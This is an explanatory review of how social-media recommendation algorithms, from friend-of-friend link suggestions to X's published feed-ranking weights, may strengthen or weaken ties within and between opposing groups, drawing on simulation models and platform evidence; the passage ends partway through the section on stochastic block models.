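# Network polarisation and recommendation algorithms: the evidence on ties within and between groups

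## Divided networks and the systems that suggest ties

Network polarisation is the division of a social network into groups with few ties between them. The groups may be parties, religious communities or the two camps in a referendum. On social media, ties depend on both users' choices and the platform's recommendation algorithms, or recommenders, which suggest accounts to follow and decide which posts users see. If users accepted the suggestions, a platform that suggested only fellow partisans would end up with a more divided network than one that suggested people at random.

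Researchers disagree about whether real recommenders work that way. Some hold that recommenders strengthen ties within groups, and others that they add ties between groups that users would not have found unaided. A third view is that users do most of the sorting themselves and would choose their own side without recommendations. Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* brought the worry that recommenders divide people to a wide public. The evidence since then has been mixed, partly because researchers count different things, so it makes sense to begin with what they count.

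### Eight people and a dam

Suppose a town is arguing over a dam. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev support it, while Eva, Finn, Gus and Hana oppose it. Ten pairs of them are friends on a social network. Five of these friendships are between supporters: Ana–Ben, Ana–Cleo, Ben–Cleo, Ben–Dev and Cleo–Dev. Among the opponents, Eva, Gus and Hana are each friends with Finn but not with one another. The two remaining friendships link a supporter with an opponent: Ana–Eva and Ben–Finn.

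Each friendship is a tie. A within-group tie links two accounts on the same side of a division, and a between-group tie links two accounts on different sides. The cross-group share is the fraction of ties that run between groups, which here is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

Whether 20% is a low share of ties across the dispute depends on the baseline it is compared with. In the town of four supporters and four opponents, 16 of the 28 possible pairs put a supporter with an opponent, so random ties would cross the dispute about 57% of the time. Compared with that, a share of 20% means the town is well sorted. In a town with 90 supporters and 10 opponents, random ties would cross only 18% of the time, so the same 20% would show no sorting.

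Homophily is the tendency of similar people to have ties with one another, whatever the cause. Ana may have picked friends who like the dam. Or Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev may have met while working for the same building firm and come to support the dam because of their jobs. A snapshot of the network looks the same in both cases, which is one reason it is hard to tell what an algorithm has added.

Ana and Dev are not friends, but both are friends with Ben and with Cleo. Two unlinked people and a contact they share form an open triangle. If Ana and Dev become friends, their triangles with Ben and Cleo close, which sociologists call triadic closure. This happens without any software because friends introduce friends. Most systems that suggest accounts to follow speed it up.

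The town has eleven open triangles, counting each unlinked pair with at least one shared contact once. Four of these pairs are within a group (Ana–Dev, Eva–Gus, Eva–Hana and Gus–Hana) and seven are between groups. A system that picked evenly among them would therefore make 64% of its suggestions across groups, compared with 20% of existing ties. This happens partly because a single cross-group tie is enough to create a cross-group suggestion. Ana is linked to Ben in her own group, and Ben is linked to Finn in the other, so the system can suggest Finn to Ana. A group of four also soon runs short of unlinked pairs. Groups of millions do not, so a real platform is unlikely to reach 64%.

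Two correct calculations on the same network can lead to opposite conclusions about the machine, depending on what its suggestions are compared with. Of its suggestions, 64% are between groups, compared with 20% of existing ties, which suggests that it mixes the town. But of the 18 pairs who are not yet friends, 14 (78%) are between groups, so compared with a random draw from those pairs, the machine favours people's own side.

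### Kinds of tie and kinds of division

Friendship on Facebook is mutual. On X, known as Twitter until 2023, one account can follow another without being followed back, and this one-way link is a follow tie. Researchers also treat exposure and engagement as ties. An exposure tie exists when the platform shows one account's post to another. An engagement tie exists when one account likes, reposts or replies to another's posts.

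The cross-group shares of a person's follow ties, exposure and engagement can differ widely, even within a single day. Suppose Ana follows Ben, Cleo and Eva, and only Eva is on the other side of the dispute. A third of Ana's follow ties are then cross-group. Two of the twenty posts in her feed that day are Eva's, so the cross-group share of her exposure is 10%. Ana replies to only one post, calling it nonsense, and that post is Eva's, so the cross-group share of her engagement is 100%. A study that reports "more contact between the sides" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which of these ties it counted.

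"Polarisation" has the same problem, only worse. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles for *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and noted at least twelve definitions of the term. Two matter most here. Structural polarisation is the division of a network into groups with few ties between them. The cross-group share is one measure of it, and other measures can disagree. Affective polarisation is people's dislike of the other political side relative to their own. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to rate each side from 0 to 100. If Ana gives supporters of the dam 80 and opponents 30, the gap is 50 points.

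A new tie between groups normally raises the share of ties that cross group lines. Its effect on how people feel depends on what they exchange through it, which can include insults. Findings about network structure are therefore not evidence about hostility unless hostility is also measured.

The terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" also need to be kept apart, though many papers use them interchangeably. Pappalardo and colleagues treat a filter bubble as something that happens to an individual, whose screen fills with items that suit their existing beliefs. They treat an echo chamber as a feature of a whole system, an environment that reinforces opinions within a group.

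### How a link recommender works

A link recommender suggests accounts to follow or befriend, as Facebook's "People You May Know" does. Twitter launched its own, "Who to Follow", on 30 July 2010 and rolled it out to all users over about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) describes how it worked, and is partly an insider account because Sharma was at Twitter.

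A platform with 400 million accounts has about 80 quadrillion pairs of them, too many to score, so the system first gathers a shortlist of candidates for each user. It usually looks among friends of friends, the accounts that the user's own contacts follow. Ana's contacts are Ben, Cleo and Eva, and their other contacts are Dev and Finn, so only Dev and Finn are on her shortlist. Gus and Hana are three steps away from Ana and are excluded, however well they might have scored. Decisions at this stage are easy to overlook because they don't appear on the screen.

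The system then scores and sorts the candidates. Twitter showed the top of the list, typically three accounts at a time, in a box beside the user's timeline that refreshed on each visit. When a suggested account was a friend of a friend, a "Followed by" line named one or more of the mutual contacts.

The user then clicks "Follow" or ignores the suggestion. Because only accepted suggestions become ties, a balanced set of suggestions can still produce mostly within-group ties. Suppose a platform shows equal numbers of within-group and between-group suggestions, and users accept 10% of the first kind and 2% of the second. Only a sixth of the new ties would then be between groups. Much of the argument in the field is about whether the platform or its users are to blame for such an imbalance.

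The user's response to each round of suggestions affects the next in two ways. First, it can change the network. If Ana accepts Finn, then Finn's friends Gus and Hana become friends of a friend, which adds two more opponents of the dam to Ana's next shortlist. If she accepts Dev, no one new appears, because Dev's only friends are Ben and Cleo. Second, in systems that learn from behaviour, engineers retrain the model on accepted and ignored suggestions. A run of ignored between-group suggestions lowers the predicted chance that anyone like Ana will accept one, so fewer appear, while a run of accepted ones has the opposite effect. Small initial leanings can therefore grow in either direction, but how much they do so in practice has to be measured.

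### Scoring the candidates

Link prediction scores unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked. The oldest methods need only the network. In the notation used here, N(u) is the set of u's contacts, and |S| is the number of members in a set S.

The common-neighbours score counts shared contacts:

CN(u, v) = |N(u) ∩ N(v)|

The Jaccard index divides that count by the number of people who are contacts of either one:

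J(u, v) = |N(u) ∩ N(v)| / |N(u) ∪ N(v)|

The Adamic–Adar score, which takes its name from the computer scientists Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar, adds up the shared contacts but gives less credit to those who know everybody. Each shared contact w contributes one divided by the natural logarithm of w's number of contacts:

AA(u, v) = Σ 1 / ln |N(w)|, summed over every w in N(u) ∩ N(v)

Ana's two candidates are Dev and Finn. Ana's contacts are Ben, Cleo and Eva. Dev's are Ben and Cleo, and Finn's are Ben, Eva, Gus and Hana. Ana shares two contacts with each candidate, so Dev and Finn have the same common-neighbours score.

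The Jaccard index breaks the draw in favour of Dev. Ana and Dev have three contacts in all and share two, which gives 2/3. Ana and Finn also share two, but Finn has more contacts that Ana doesn't, so their total is five and the index is 2/5.

Adamic–Adar instead ranks Finn above Dev, because it gives more weight to shared friends who have few friends themselves. Ben has four friends, Cleo three and Eva two. Dev's score, through Ben and Cleo, is 1/ln 4 + 1/ln 3, or 0.72 + 0.91 = 1.63. Finn's score, through Ben and Eva, is 1/ln 4 + 1/ln 2, or 0.72 + 1.44 = 2.16.

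| Score for Ana | Dev (same side) | Finn (other side) |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 2 | 2 |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Adamic–Adar | 1.63 | 2.16 |
| Two-step random walk | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Opinions about the dam affect these formulas only through the pattern of ties, yet the choice of formula determines whether Ana's top suggestion is within her group or between groups. The example shows that claims about "the algorithm" are too general unless they specify the formula. It doesn't show that Jaccard is the more divisive formula, because the two might swap places in another town.

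Follow ties have a direction, so the formulas need adapting. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) uses a directed Jaccard index, which compares the accounts that one person follows with the accounts that follow the other.

The last row of the table comes from a different family of methods, which send an imaginary walker through the network. In Personalized PageRank, the walker starts at Ana, moves to one of Ana's contacts at random, then to one of that person's contacts, and so on. At every step, the walker has a fixed chance of jumping back to Ana. A candidate's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends at that candidate's account. Ordinary PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages, works the same way except that the jump can land anywhere in the network. Jumping back to Ana makes the score personal by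 favouring accounts that many short paths connect to Ana.

Su and colleagues simplify this to a walk of exactly two steps. From Ana, the walker is equally likely to go to Ben, Cleo or Eva. Eva has two contacts, so half of the walks that reach her go on to Finn, as do a quarter of those that reach Ben. Finn therefore receives a quarter of all two-step walks from Ana, and the same calculation gives Dev 7 in 36, or about 0.19. They also proved that in a network with random wiring, where each account keeps its given numbers of followers and follows, the chance that the walk lands on a particular account is almost exactly that account's number of followers divided by the total number of follow ties. An account with ten times the followers therefore gets about ten times the suggestions. If one side of a dispute has most of the famous accounts, the method will tend to favour that side in its suggestions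 to everybody, unless ties are sorted strongly enough to keep the walker on the side where it started.

Twitter's "Who to Follow" used a method called SALSA, which Cinus and colleagues also describe. It first runs Personalized PageRank from the user and keeps the highest-scoring accounts as "hubs". The accounts that the hubs follow, called "authorities", are the candidates for recommendation. The system then builds a graph with hubs on one side and authorities on the other, links each hub to the authorities it follows, and passes scores back and forth along the links.

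At the start the user has the entire score. In each round, each hub splits its score equally among the authorities it follows, each authority then splits what it has received among the hubs that follow it, and the user gets a fixed top-up to keep the scores from drifting away from the user. After enough rounds the scores settle, and the authorities with the highest scores become the suggestions. A hub scores highly if it follows much the same accounts as the user, and an authority scores highly if such hubs follow it. In a divided network, the people who follow the same accounts as Ana are mostly on Ana's side, but the method cannot distinguish whether that is because of the dam or a shared taste in football.

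Su and colleagues note that systems that suggest friends of friends typically work better than those that match people by content. Signals about what people like are fairly weak on a social network, and closeness in the network seems to be valuable in itself.

Newer systems learn their scores by representing each account as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map with many dimensions. Training adjusts the numbers until accounts that follow or interact with each other lie close together, and closeness then serves as the score. Unlike a friend-of-friend list, these systems can suggest a person with whom the user shares no contacts, so in the town they could suggest Gus to Ana.

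The code that Twitter first released in 2023 includes two systems of this kind. X's overview of the code lists TwHIN, which produces dense embeddings for users and posts, and SimClusters, which detects communities and describes each account by a list of numbers showing which communities it belongs to. According to *Cluster Explorer*, a personal site that explains the system, SimClusters finds about 145,000 communities from the pattern of who follows the 20 million most-followed accounts. Most numbers in an account's list are zero because the account doesn't belong to most of the communities.

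Suppose Ana is 0.7 in a pro-dam community and 0.3 in a gardening one, Dev is wholly in the pro-dam community, and Finn is half in an anti-dam community and half in the gardening one. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives Ana and Dev a score of 0.7, and Ana and Finn a score of 0.15. If few people follow accounts on both sides of a dispute, the method will tend to find a separate community for each side, even without being given any information that a dispute exists. Ana and Finn still score above zero because both belong partly to the gardening community. The amount of contact such a system produces between groups therefore depends on how much of people's following is unrelated to the dispute.

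### Feed rankers

A feed ranker chooses and orders the posts a user sees. Like a link recommender, it gathers candidates, scores them and shows the highest-scoring ones. But a link recommender suggests accounts, and a tie forms only when the user accepts, whereas a feed ranker creates an exposure tie as soon as a post appears on the screen. These ties last a few seconds, and the user's next visit creates new ones.

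The source of the candidate posts matters most for division. If they come only from accounts the user follows, the ranker can reorder posts from the user's existing circle but cannot widen it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) gives Twitter's timeline and Facebook's News Feed as examples of feeds that draw mostly on what a user follows, and Google News and Netflix as platforms where following does not exist. Twitter's timeline soon changed, and in 2023 the company reported that, on average, half the posts in its "For You" timeline came from accounts the user did not follow.

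Twitter named a model called Real Graph as the most important component for the half of the feed that came from followed accounts. It predicted how likely two users were to engage with each other, and the higher the prediction, the more of an author's posts were included. X notes in its overview of the code that one source for the other half was a service that picked accounts the user might want to follow and supplied their posts. A link recommender was therefore supplying posts to the feed ranker, so a user could start seeing posts from a recommended account without ever being shown a "Follow" suggestion.

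A post by a stranger can lead to a lasting tie. Suppose Ana sees a post by Gus, opens the profile and follows Gus. The exposure tie has now become a follow tie. Gus's posts enter the shortlist for Ana's feed as posts from a followed account, and the accounts Gus follows enter the link recommender's shortlist as friends of a friend. Researchers who study only the suggestion box, or only the mix of posts in the feed, will miss ties that form this way.

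### What X has published about its current system

X replaced much of the 2023 system and has released several versions of the new code, the first on 20 January 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The notes to the 15 May 2026 release give the clearest outline, describing the "For You" feed stage by stage (X, 2026).

One component, Thunder, holds recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches posts from everyone else. It has two parts: one turns the user and the user's history of likes, replies and so on into an embedding, the other turns every post into one, and the system fetches the posts that lie closest to the user. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, takes what is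 left and predicts how likely the user is to do each of a range of things: like, reply, repost, open the profile, follow the author, mute, block, report. The score is a weighted sum,

score = Σ weight × predicted probability of the action

and the posts with the highest scores go to the screen. In the same notes X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and leaves relevance to the model, which works from what the user has engaged with before.

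The weights X uses to score posts became public on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −31.2 for a block and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance of an action, not the number of times people have taken it. X's developers added this explanation to the code the next day, after readers had begun to say that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. After adding up the weighted chances, the system multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted.

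In an example with invented probabilities, Ana follows Ben, and the model predicts a 10% chance that she will like his new post and a 1% chance that she will reply. The post's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. Ana does not follow Gus, and the predictions for his post are 8% for a like, 1% for a reply and 2% for a follow. Its score is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.17, which the discount reduces to 0.13, still above Ben's. Without the term for a possible follow, Gus's post would have scored 0.07 and ranked below Ben's. The feed therefore gives extra weight to posts that look likely to produce new follows, whichever group the followed account belongs to.

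Another rule favours the ties a user already has. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, reported on 13 July that X had begun to favour posts by people who follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports that X does this by raising the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual contacts. If Ana and Ben follow each other and the bonus applies, Ben's score rises from 0.10 to 0.25 and he ranks first again. Where most mutual ties are within groups, a rule like this will tend to favour within-group exposure without being designed to.

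A predicted reply counts the same whether it is likely to be friendly or furious, so a post that Ana is likely to attack can score as well as one she is likely to applaud. A predicted block or mute lowers the score. According to an interpretation of the March 2023 documentation relayed by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a predicted reply was then worth 27 predicted retweets. By August 2026, the ratio of reply to repost had fallen to 5.

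The new system still uses older methods. Antipov reports that the August release uses SimClusters alongside Phoenix to find posts from outside a user's follows, and an undated X help page, *Communities Recommendations*, indicates that the platform also uses SimClusters to suggest interest groups to join. BestHub's *Inside X's New For‑You Recommendation Pipeline*, which summarises the May code, mentions a Jaccard score for mutual follows among the data the system attaches to each candidate post. "Who to Follow" also remains. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code shows it as a box in the sixth position of the feed, so follow suggestions now appear alongside ranked posts.

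These details go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick examined a release from after 24 November 2026, also with the help of AI, and found that the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, while the weight on a follow was still 4. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72, in four steps. A scheme that tests new posts by smaller accounts on strangers now reaches only people who read the language of the post. This change is probably routine in most places, but in a country where the two sides speak different languages, it removes one way for a post to reach the other side.

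Published code also leaves out much of what a researcher would want. In *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, since the role of X's AI model Grok in ranking posts remained unclear. Later releases clarified some of this. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, told TechCrunch that the August release contains the central code that retrieves and orders posts. The stated aim was to let outsiders audit it. But the material X supplied for experiments consists of synthetic data and scaled-down models. An outsider can see that a follow has a weight of 4, but not the probability the system assigns to a given supporter of the dam following a given opponent. That probability, learned from millions of people's past behaviour, has far more influence than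 any weight in the file on which side of a division a post comes from. Finding it requires observing what the system shows to real accounts or experimenting on the system. X's numbers also don't apply to Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, which run their own systems.

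## The view that recommenders strengthen ties within groups

The argument for this view is that people on the same side of a division tend to know the same people, so a system that suggests friends of friends will tend to suggest them to each other. Each suggestion they accept adds another shared contact within the group, which makes the next suggestions more one-sided.

Suppose the dispute over the dam spreads to a large city with two equal camps, where 80% of each person's friends are on that person's own side. If we pick one of Ana's friends at random, then one of that friend's other friends, the second person has a 68% chance of being on Ana's side. This happens when both friendships are within a camp (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are between camps (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). For a stranger picked at random, the chance is 50%.

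But 68% is also less than 80%. If Ana accepted such suggestions without selecting among them, her new ties would be more mixed than her old ones, and the loop would weaken. For the loop to continue, something must raise the share of within-group ties among new ties above the share among existing ones. This could be a ranking that favours the candidates with the most shared contacts, a preference among users for their own side, or a platform that favours agreement. The main models behind this view each include one of these mechanisms.

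Before Pariser's book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a related worry in *Republic.com* (2001), warning that people who can filter their own news will hear mostly from those who agree with them. Pariser blamed the companies rather than the readers. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) summarises his idea as the claim that platforms steer people towards views like their own, through follow suggestions as well as ranked feeds, to raise engagement and advertising revenue. *Differentiation without Distancing*, a modelling paper from 2013, repeats the concern about linking algorithms, describing them as a source of homophily that may be "neither wanted nor recognized by users".

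### Two camps that nobody chose

*Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) examines whether link recommendations could polarise a population in which nobody seeks out people with similar opinions. Earlier models had mostly produced polarisation by letting people link to others who shared their views. In this model, the recommender suggests links using only shared contacts, without any information about opinions.

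Each simulated person's opinion on one topic is a number whose sign gives the side and whose size gives the strength. Opinions start at random. The starting ties form a Watts–Strogatz network, according to *Modeling algorithms such as “people you may know” and its effects*, a student's summary of the paper. In such a network, most people's friends know one another, but a few long-range ties keep everyone within a few steps of everyone else. The simulation then repeatedly updates ties and opinions in turn.

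Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, a follow-up from Santos's group, write out the rule for ties. The chance that person i gets a suggestion to link to j is

S(i, j) = [|N(i) ∩ N(j)| (1 − 2ε) + ε]^η / Σ [|N(i) ∩ N(k)| (1 − 2ε) + ε]^η

where the sum runs over every k who is not yet linked to i. The small number ε gives people with no shared contacts a slight chance of a suggestion. The exponent η sets how much shared contacts count. Suppose Ana has three candidates, who share one, two and four contacts with her. If η is 0, each has a one in three chance. If η is 1, their chances are about 14%, 29% and 57%, and if η is 2, they are 5%, 19% and 76%. Ana always accepts the suggestion and then drops one of her old ties at random, so the number of ties stays constant. Opinions play no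 part in either step.

Raising the exponent η can make suggestions fall within a camp more often than existing ties do, which the loop needs. In the city, two people on the same side share about twice as many contacts as two people on different sides (68 to 32). With η at 1, about 68% of suggestions stay within a camp. With η at 2, the ratio is squared and the share rises to about 82%, just above the 80% for existing ties. This calculation is rough, but it is consistent with Dantas Franco and colleagues' finding that, when suggestions relied mainly on shared contacts, polarisation appeared only when η was above 1.

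Opinions change by a second rule, which the 2026 paper gives as

new x(i) = γ x(i) + K × the average of tanh(α x(j)) over i's contacts

The first term makes an opinion fade slowly when nobody talks about the topic. The second adds the influence of contacts. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so even a contact with an extreme opinion has limited influence. The number α sets how strongly opinions come across, and is higher for more controversial topics. Suppose Ana's opinion is 2 and she has three contacts. With the paper's usual values (γ = 0.99, K = 0.1, α = 0.3), her opinion rises to 2.03 if all three are also at 2, but slips to just under 2 if one of them is at −2 instead.

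The student's summary describes three outcomes, averaged over 100 runs. When α is low, everyone drifts to neutral. When α is higher and shared contacts have little influence, the whole population moves to one side. When α is high and shared contacts have a lot of influence, the network splits into two camps with opposite opinions. Tight clusters form first, and each can settle on its own side because its members hear mostly from one another. Santos and colleagues call the results "inadvertent echo chambers".

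With the 2026 values, random suggestions prevent division in this model but not extremism. People who get them end up agreeing on an opinion close to 10 or −10, the most extreme opinions the rule allows.

Mixing could also backfire if contact with opponents hardens people's views. Santos and colleagues therefore ran a version in which some people move towards out-group contacts and others move away from them. Linking people who shared few contacts still moderated opinions. This helps address the concern for a mixed population, but not for one in which everyone moves away.

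The model shows that a recommender can divide a network without knowing anyone's politics, but not that real recommenders do so. Its users accept every suggestion and get new ties in no other way, and η is a simulation parameter that nobody has measured on a platform. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, the three researchers call it likely that current systems favour people who already share many friends. Levin went further in Princeton University's *Political polarization and its echo chambers* (2021), saying that the phenomenon "has likely sped and reinforced the segmentation of our societies". The same article describes the model as one in which people prefer to connect with those who share their opinions, an assumption the researchers had set out to avoid. Another simulation, *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), also finds that friend-of-a-friend rewiring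 raises polarisation.

### How a small preference grows

Most people do have some preference for their own side. In *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018) worked out how far triadic closure can magnify that preference. In their model, each person belongs permanently to one of two groups. At each step, one person meets a candidate, who is a friend of a friend with probability c and otherwise a random member of the population. The person accepts a candidate from the same group with probability s and one from the other group with probability 1 − s, so s = 0.5 means no preference. Each new tie replaces an old one picked at random.

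If two groups are of equal size, s is 0.7 and people meet only at random, 70% of ties end up within groups, which reflects the preference alone. The share rises if 80% of meetings come through friends of friends. In a network where 70% of ties are within groups, 58% of friends of friends are in the same group, and people accept candidates from their own group more readily, so 75% of new ties are within groups. Once the whole network has reached 75%, the same calculation gives 78% for the next ties, and the share eventually settles at about 82.5%. Ties between groups have then fallen from 30% to 17.5% of the total, with no change in the preference.

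Asikainen and colleagues found that if every new tie came through a friend of a friend, even a moderate preference for similar people would split the network completely. Without that preference, such ties cannot keep a network sorted, because friends of friends are more mixed than friends. In the model by Santos and colleagues, camps form without any such preference because people change their opinions to match their contacts. The Asikainen model is therefore the better guide to traits that people seldom change, such as religion, and the Santos model to opinions that are still forming.

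They also worked backwards from a real network, assuming a value of c and solving for the preference that would produce the observed ties. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the smaller group.

| Network | Division | Preference if no ties come from closure | Preference if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US political blogs | party | 0.909 / 0.902 | 0.665 / 0.664 |
| Facebook, University of Pennsylvania | class year | 0.734 / 0.748 | 0.649 / 0.633 |
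| Primary school contacts | gender | 0.656 / 0.605 | 0.595 / 0.602 |
| Last.fm friendships | gender | 0.621 / 0.540 | 0.588 / 0.550 |
| Mobile phone calls | gender | 0.555 / 0.526 | 0.540 / 0.535 |

The blogs show the largest effect. Taken at face value, their links suggest that bloggers favoured their own party by about ten to one, but a preference of two to one would be enough to produce this pattern if all the links came through closure. Up to 60% of the apparent preference, measured from the neutral point of 0.5, could be amplification. The maximum estimate of amplification was also positive for both groups in each of the 100 university Facebook networks examined. Among male callers and male Last.fm users, however, closure seems to have hidden a little of the preference.

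These estimates are upper limits. A single snapshot of a network isn't enough to determine c, and the method assumes that the network has settled and that nothing else shapes it. The blog and Facebook data date from 2005, five years before Twitter began to suggest accounts, and the triangles in them closed largely because people introduced friends or followed links. The case against recommenders depends on whether software raises c above the level people would reach by themselves, which can't be determined from these data. A theoretical reply, *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022), also shows that whether closure appears to increase segregation depends on the baseline used for comparison.

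If software does raise c, the damage may be hard to undo. In some versions of the model, the final state of the network depends on its history as well as on current preferences, so two networks with identical users can stay sorted to different degrees. Asikainen and colleagues conclude that any intervention should come early. They also found that high closure with a moderate preference can turn one group into a core that almost everybody links to and the other into its periphery, so more closure doesn't always produce two isolated groups.

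### A platform that avoids disagreement

Chitra and Musco study feeds rather than follow suggestions. Their platform cannot add people to anyone's circle, only change how much each pair interacts. The model takes over an older rule for opinions, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Everyone has an innate opinion between −1 and 1, which never changes, and an expressed opinion, which is the average of the innate one and the opinions that contacts express:

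z(i) = [s(i) + Σ w(i, j) z(j)] / [1 + Σ w(i, j)]

Here s(i) is the innate opinion, z(i) the expressed one, and w(i, j) the amount of interaction between i and j.

The platform wants people to see posts they agree with, on the theory that agreement keeps them engaged. So it adjusts the weights of ties to minimise disagreement, the sum over all ties of w(i, j) × (z(i) − z(j))², where w(i, j) is the weight of the tie between i and j, and z(i) is i's opinion. Each person's total interaction must stay the same, and the overall change to the weights must stay below a fraction ε of their original size. Opinions then settle, the platform adjusts the weights again, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes. Polarisation here is a property of opinions, measured as the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion.

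Chitra and Musco ran this on two real networks, one of 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election and one of 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum. They estimated opinions from the tone of people's posts. With ε at 0.5, polarisation rose by a factor of about 60 on the Twitter network and about 700 on the Reddit one.

Factors that large are possible only because polarisation started close to zero. Since it has a maximum, a 700-fold rise means that the Reddit network began at less than 0.15% of that maximum. Chitra and Musco call this starting point "fragile consensus" and explain it with an idealised network of two camps, n people in each, with innate opinions of 1 and −1. If q is the chance of a tie between two people in different camps, the expected network has

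polarisation = 2n / (2nq + 1)²

The product nq is the average number of between-group ties per person, and the maximum polarisation is 2n. Polarisation is 0.8% of that maximum when people average five such ties each, and 11% when they average one. The formula doesn't include the number of ties within groups. On this account, a feed does harm by removing people's last few ties to the other group, however many ties they have within their own.

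On the Reddit network, disagreement also rose whenever ε was below 0.7, so the platform was failing at its own goal of reducing it. This result fits poorly with the idea of a platform that profits from division, and a platform that noticed the rise might stop. An example with two people shows how this can happen. If their innate opinions are 1 and −1 and their tie has a weight of 1, they express opinions of 1/3 and −1/3. If the weight is halved, they express 1/2 and −1/2. The tie is weaker, but the gap between their expressed opinions is wide enough that disagreement rises from 0.44 to 0.50. Chitra and Musco also found that a slight change to the platform's objective greatly reduced the effect, while adding at most 5% to disagreement.

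The model's weakest assumption is that platforms minimise disagreement. X's ranker scores predicted replies, whether friendly or hostile, and a company that profits from arguments has a reason to keep showing users some people they disagree with. The model is best read as a warning about how sensitive opinions might be to small changes in a feed, if people do average the opinions they hear.

### Facebook's 64%

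The most quoted number in support of this view comes from an internal Facebook presentation given in 2016 by Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at the company. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 26 May 2020, described the presentation. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly the features "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Its conclusion was that "Our recommendation systems grow the problem."

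This is observational evidence from real users, which the models can't provide, and it comes from people who could see the logs. It shows that Facebook's suggestions were the main route into these groups, but not how many of the people who joined that way would have found the groups anyway, by search or through a friend. Horwitz and Seetharaman also didn't report what share of joins to other kinds of group came from suggestions. If it was also 64% for gardening groups, the tools were promoting all groups equally, including extremist ones. That would be bad for Facebook, but only a lower figure for gardening, such as 30%, would mean that the algorithm itself favoured extremist groups.

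Joining a group also differs from forming a tie with another account. It creates exposure ties to the other members, and the report doesn't show which side those members were on or what the newcomers believed before joining. Facebook's data scientists found that some groups, often ones about hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. A system that suggests groups can therefore produce ties both within and between sides.

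A company spokeswoman told the Journal that Facebook had "learned a lot since 2016". Election Law Blog quotes a later Journal report in which the company said it had fixed the recommendation problems. Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook* reports that Facebook announced its recommendation tools would no longer recommend political groups. The 64% figure therefore comes from a system that Facebook says it has since changed.

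### What the view predicts

If this view is right, ties that come from suggestions should connect members of the same group more often than ties the same people form without suggestions. Switching off a friend-of-a-friend recommender for a random set of users, or replacing its suggestions with random ones, should raise the cross-group share of their new ties. The difference should grow with time, because the recommender bases new suggestions on existing ties, so an experiment that lasts a few weeks could miss most of the effect.

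The models also predict where the effect should be strongest. *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics* (Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla, 2023) simulates a network that adds random friend-of-a-friend ties while people drop ties to those they disagree with. Together, the two processes polarised the network heavily, but it did not polarise much when random choice replaced either one. Very dense networks also did not polarise much, because almost everybody in them is a friend of a friend, which makes the suggestions close to random. Recommenders should therefore have a larger effect on platforms where people often unfollow opponents, and in sparse networks. For feeds, the formula for fragile consensus implies that hiding one opponent's posts should affect a person who sees two opponents far more than one who sees twenty.

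A platform could also test amplification directly by showing users equal numbers of otherwise similar accounts from each side and counting how many of each they follow. This would measure users' preference for their own side without the influence of the existing network. If that preference were much weaker than the sorting in their existing ties, something else would have to account for the difference, and closure would be a strong candidate. If the two matched, little of the sorting could be attributed to a recommender.

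## The view that recommenders add ties between groups

Ana's friends in the pro-dam camp have already introduced her to many of their own friends there. A link recommender can't suggest people she is already friends with. The friends of friends who remain are more likely to be people her circle would not have introduced to her, such as opponents of the dam who know one of her neighbours. If enough users accept such suggestions, the recommender makes the network less divided.

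Rediet Abebe, Nicole Immorlica, Jon Kleinberg, Brendan Lucier and Ali Shirali formalised this intuition and proved theorems about it in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*. They present their results as a challenge to a long-held belief that triadic closure amplifies homophily. Most of the results apply to closure in general, whether people are introduced by a mutual friend or through software.

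### Why friends of friends are more mixed than friends

The simplest setting is the stochastic block model, a standard way to generate random networks with groups. Two people have a tie with probability p if they are in the same group and q if they are in different groups, independently of every other pair. Homophily means that p is greater than q.

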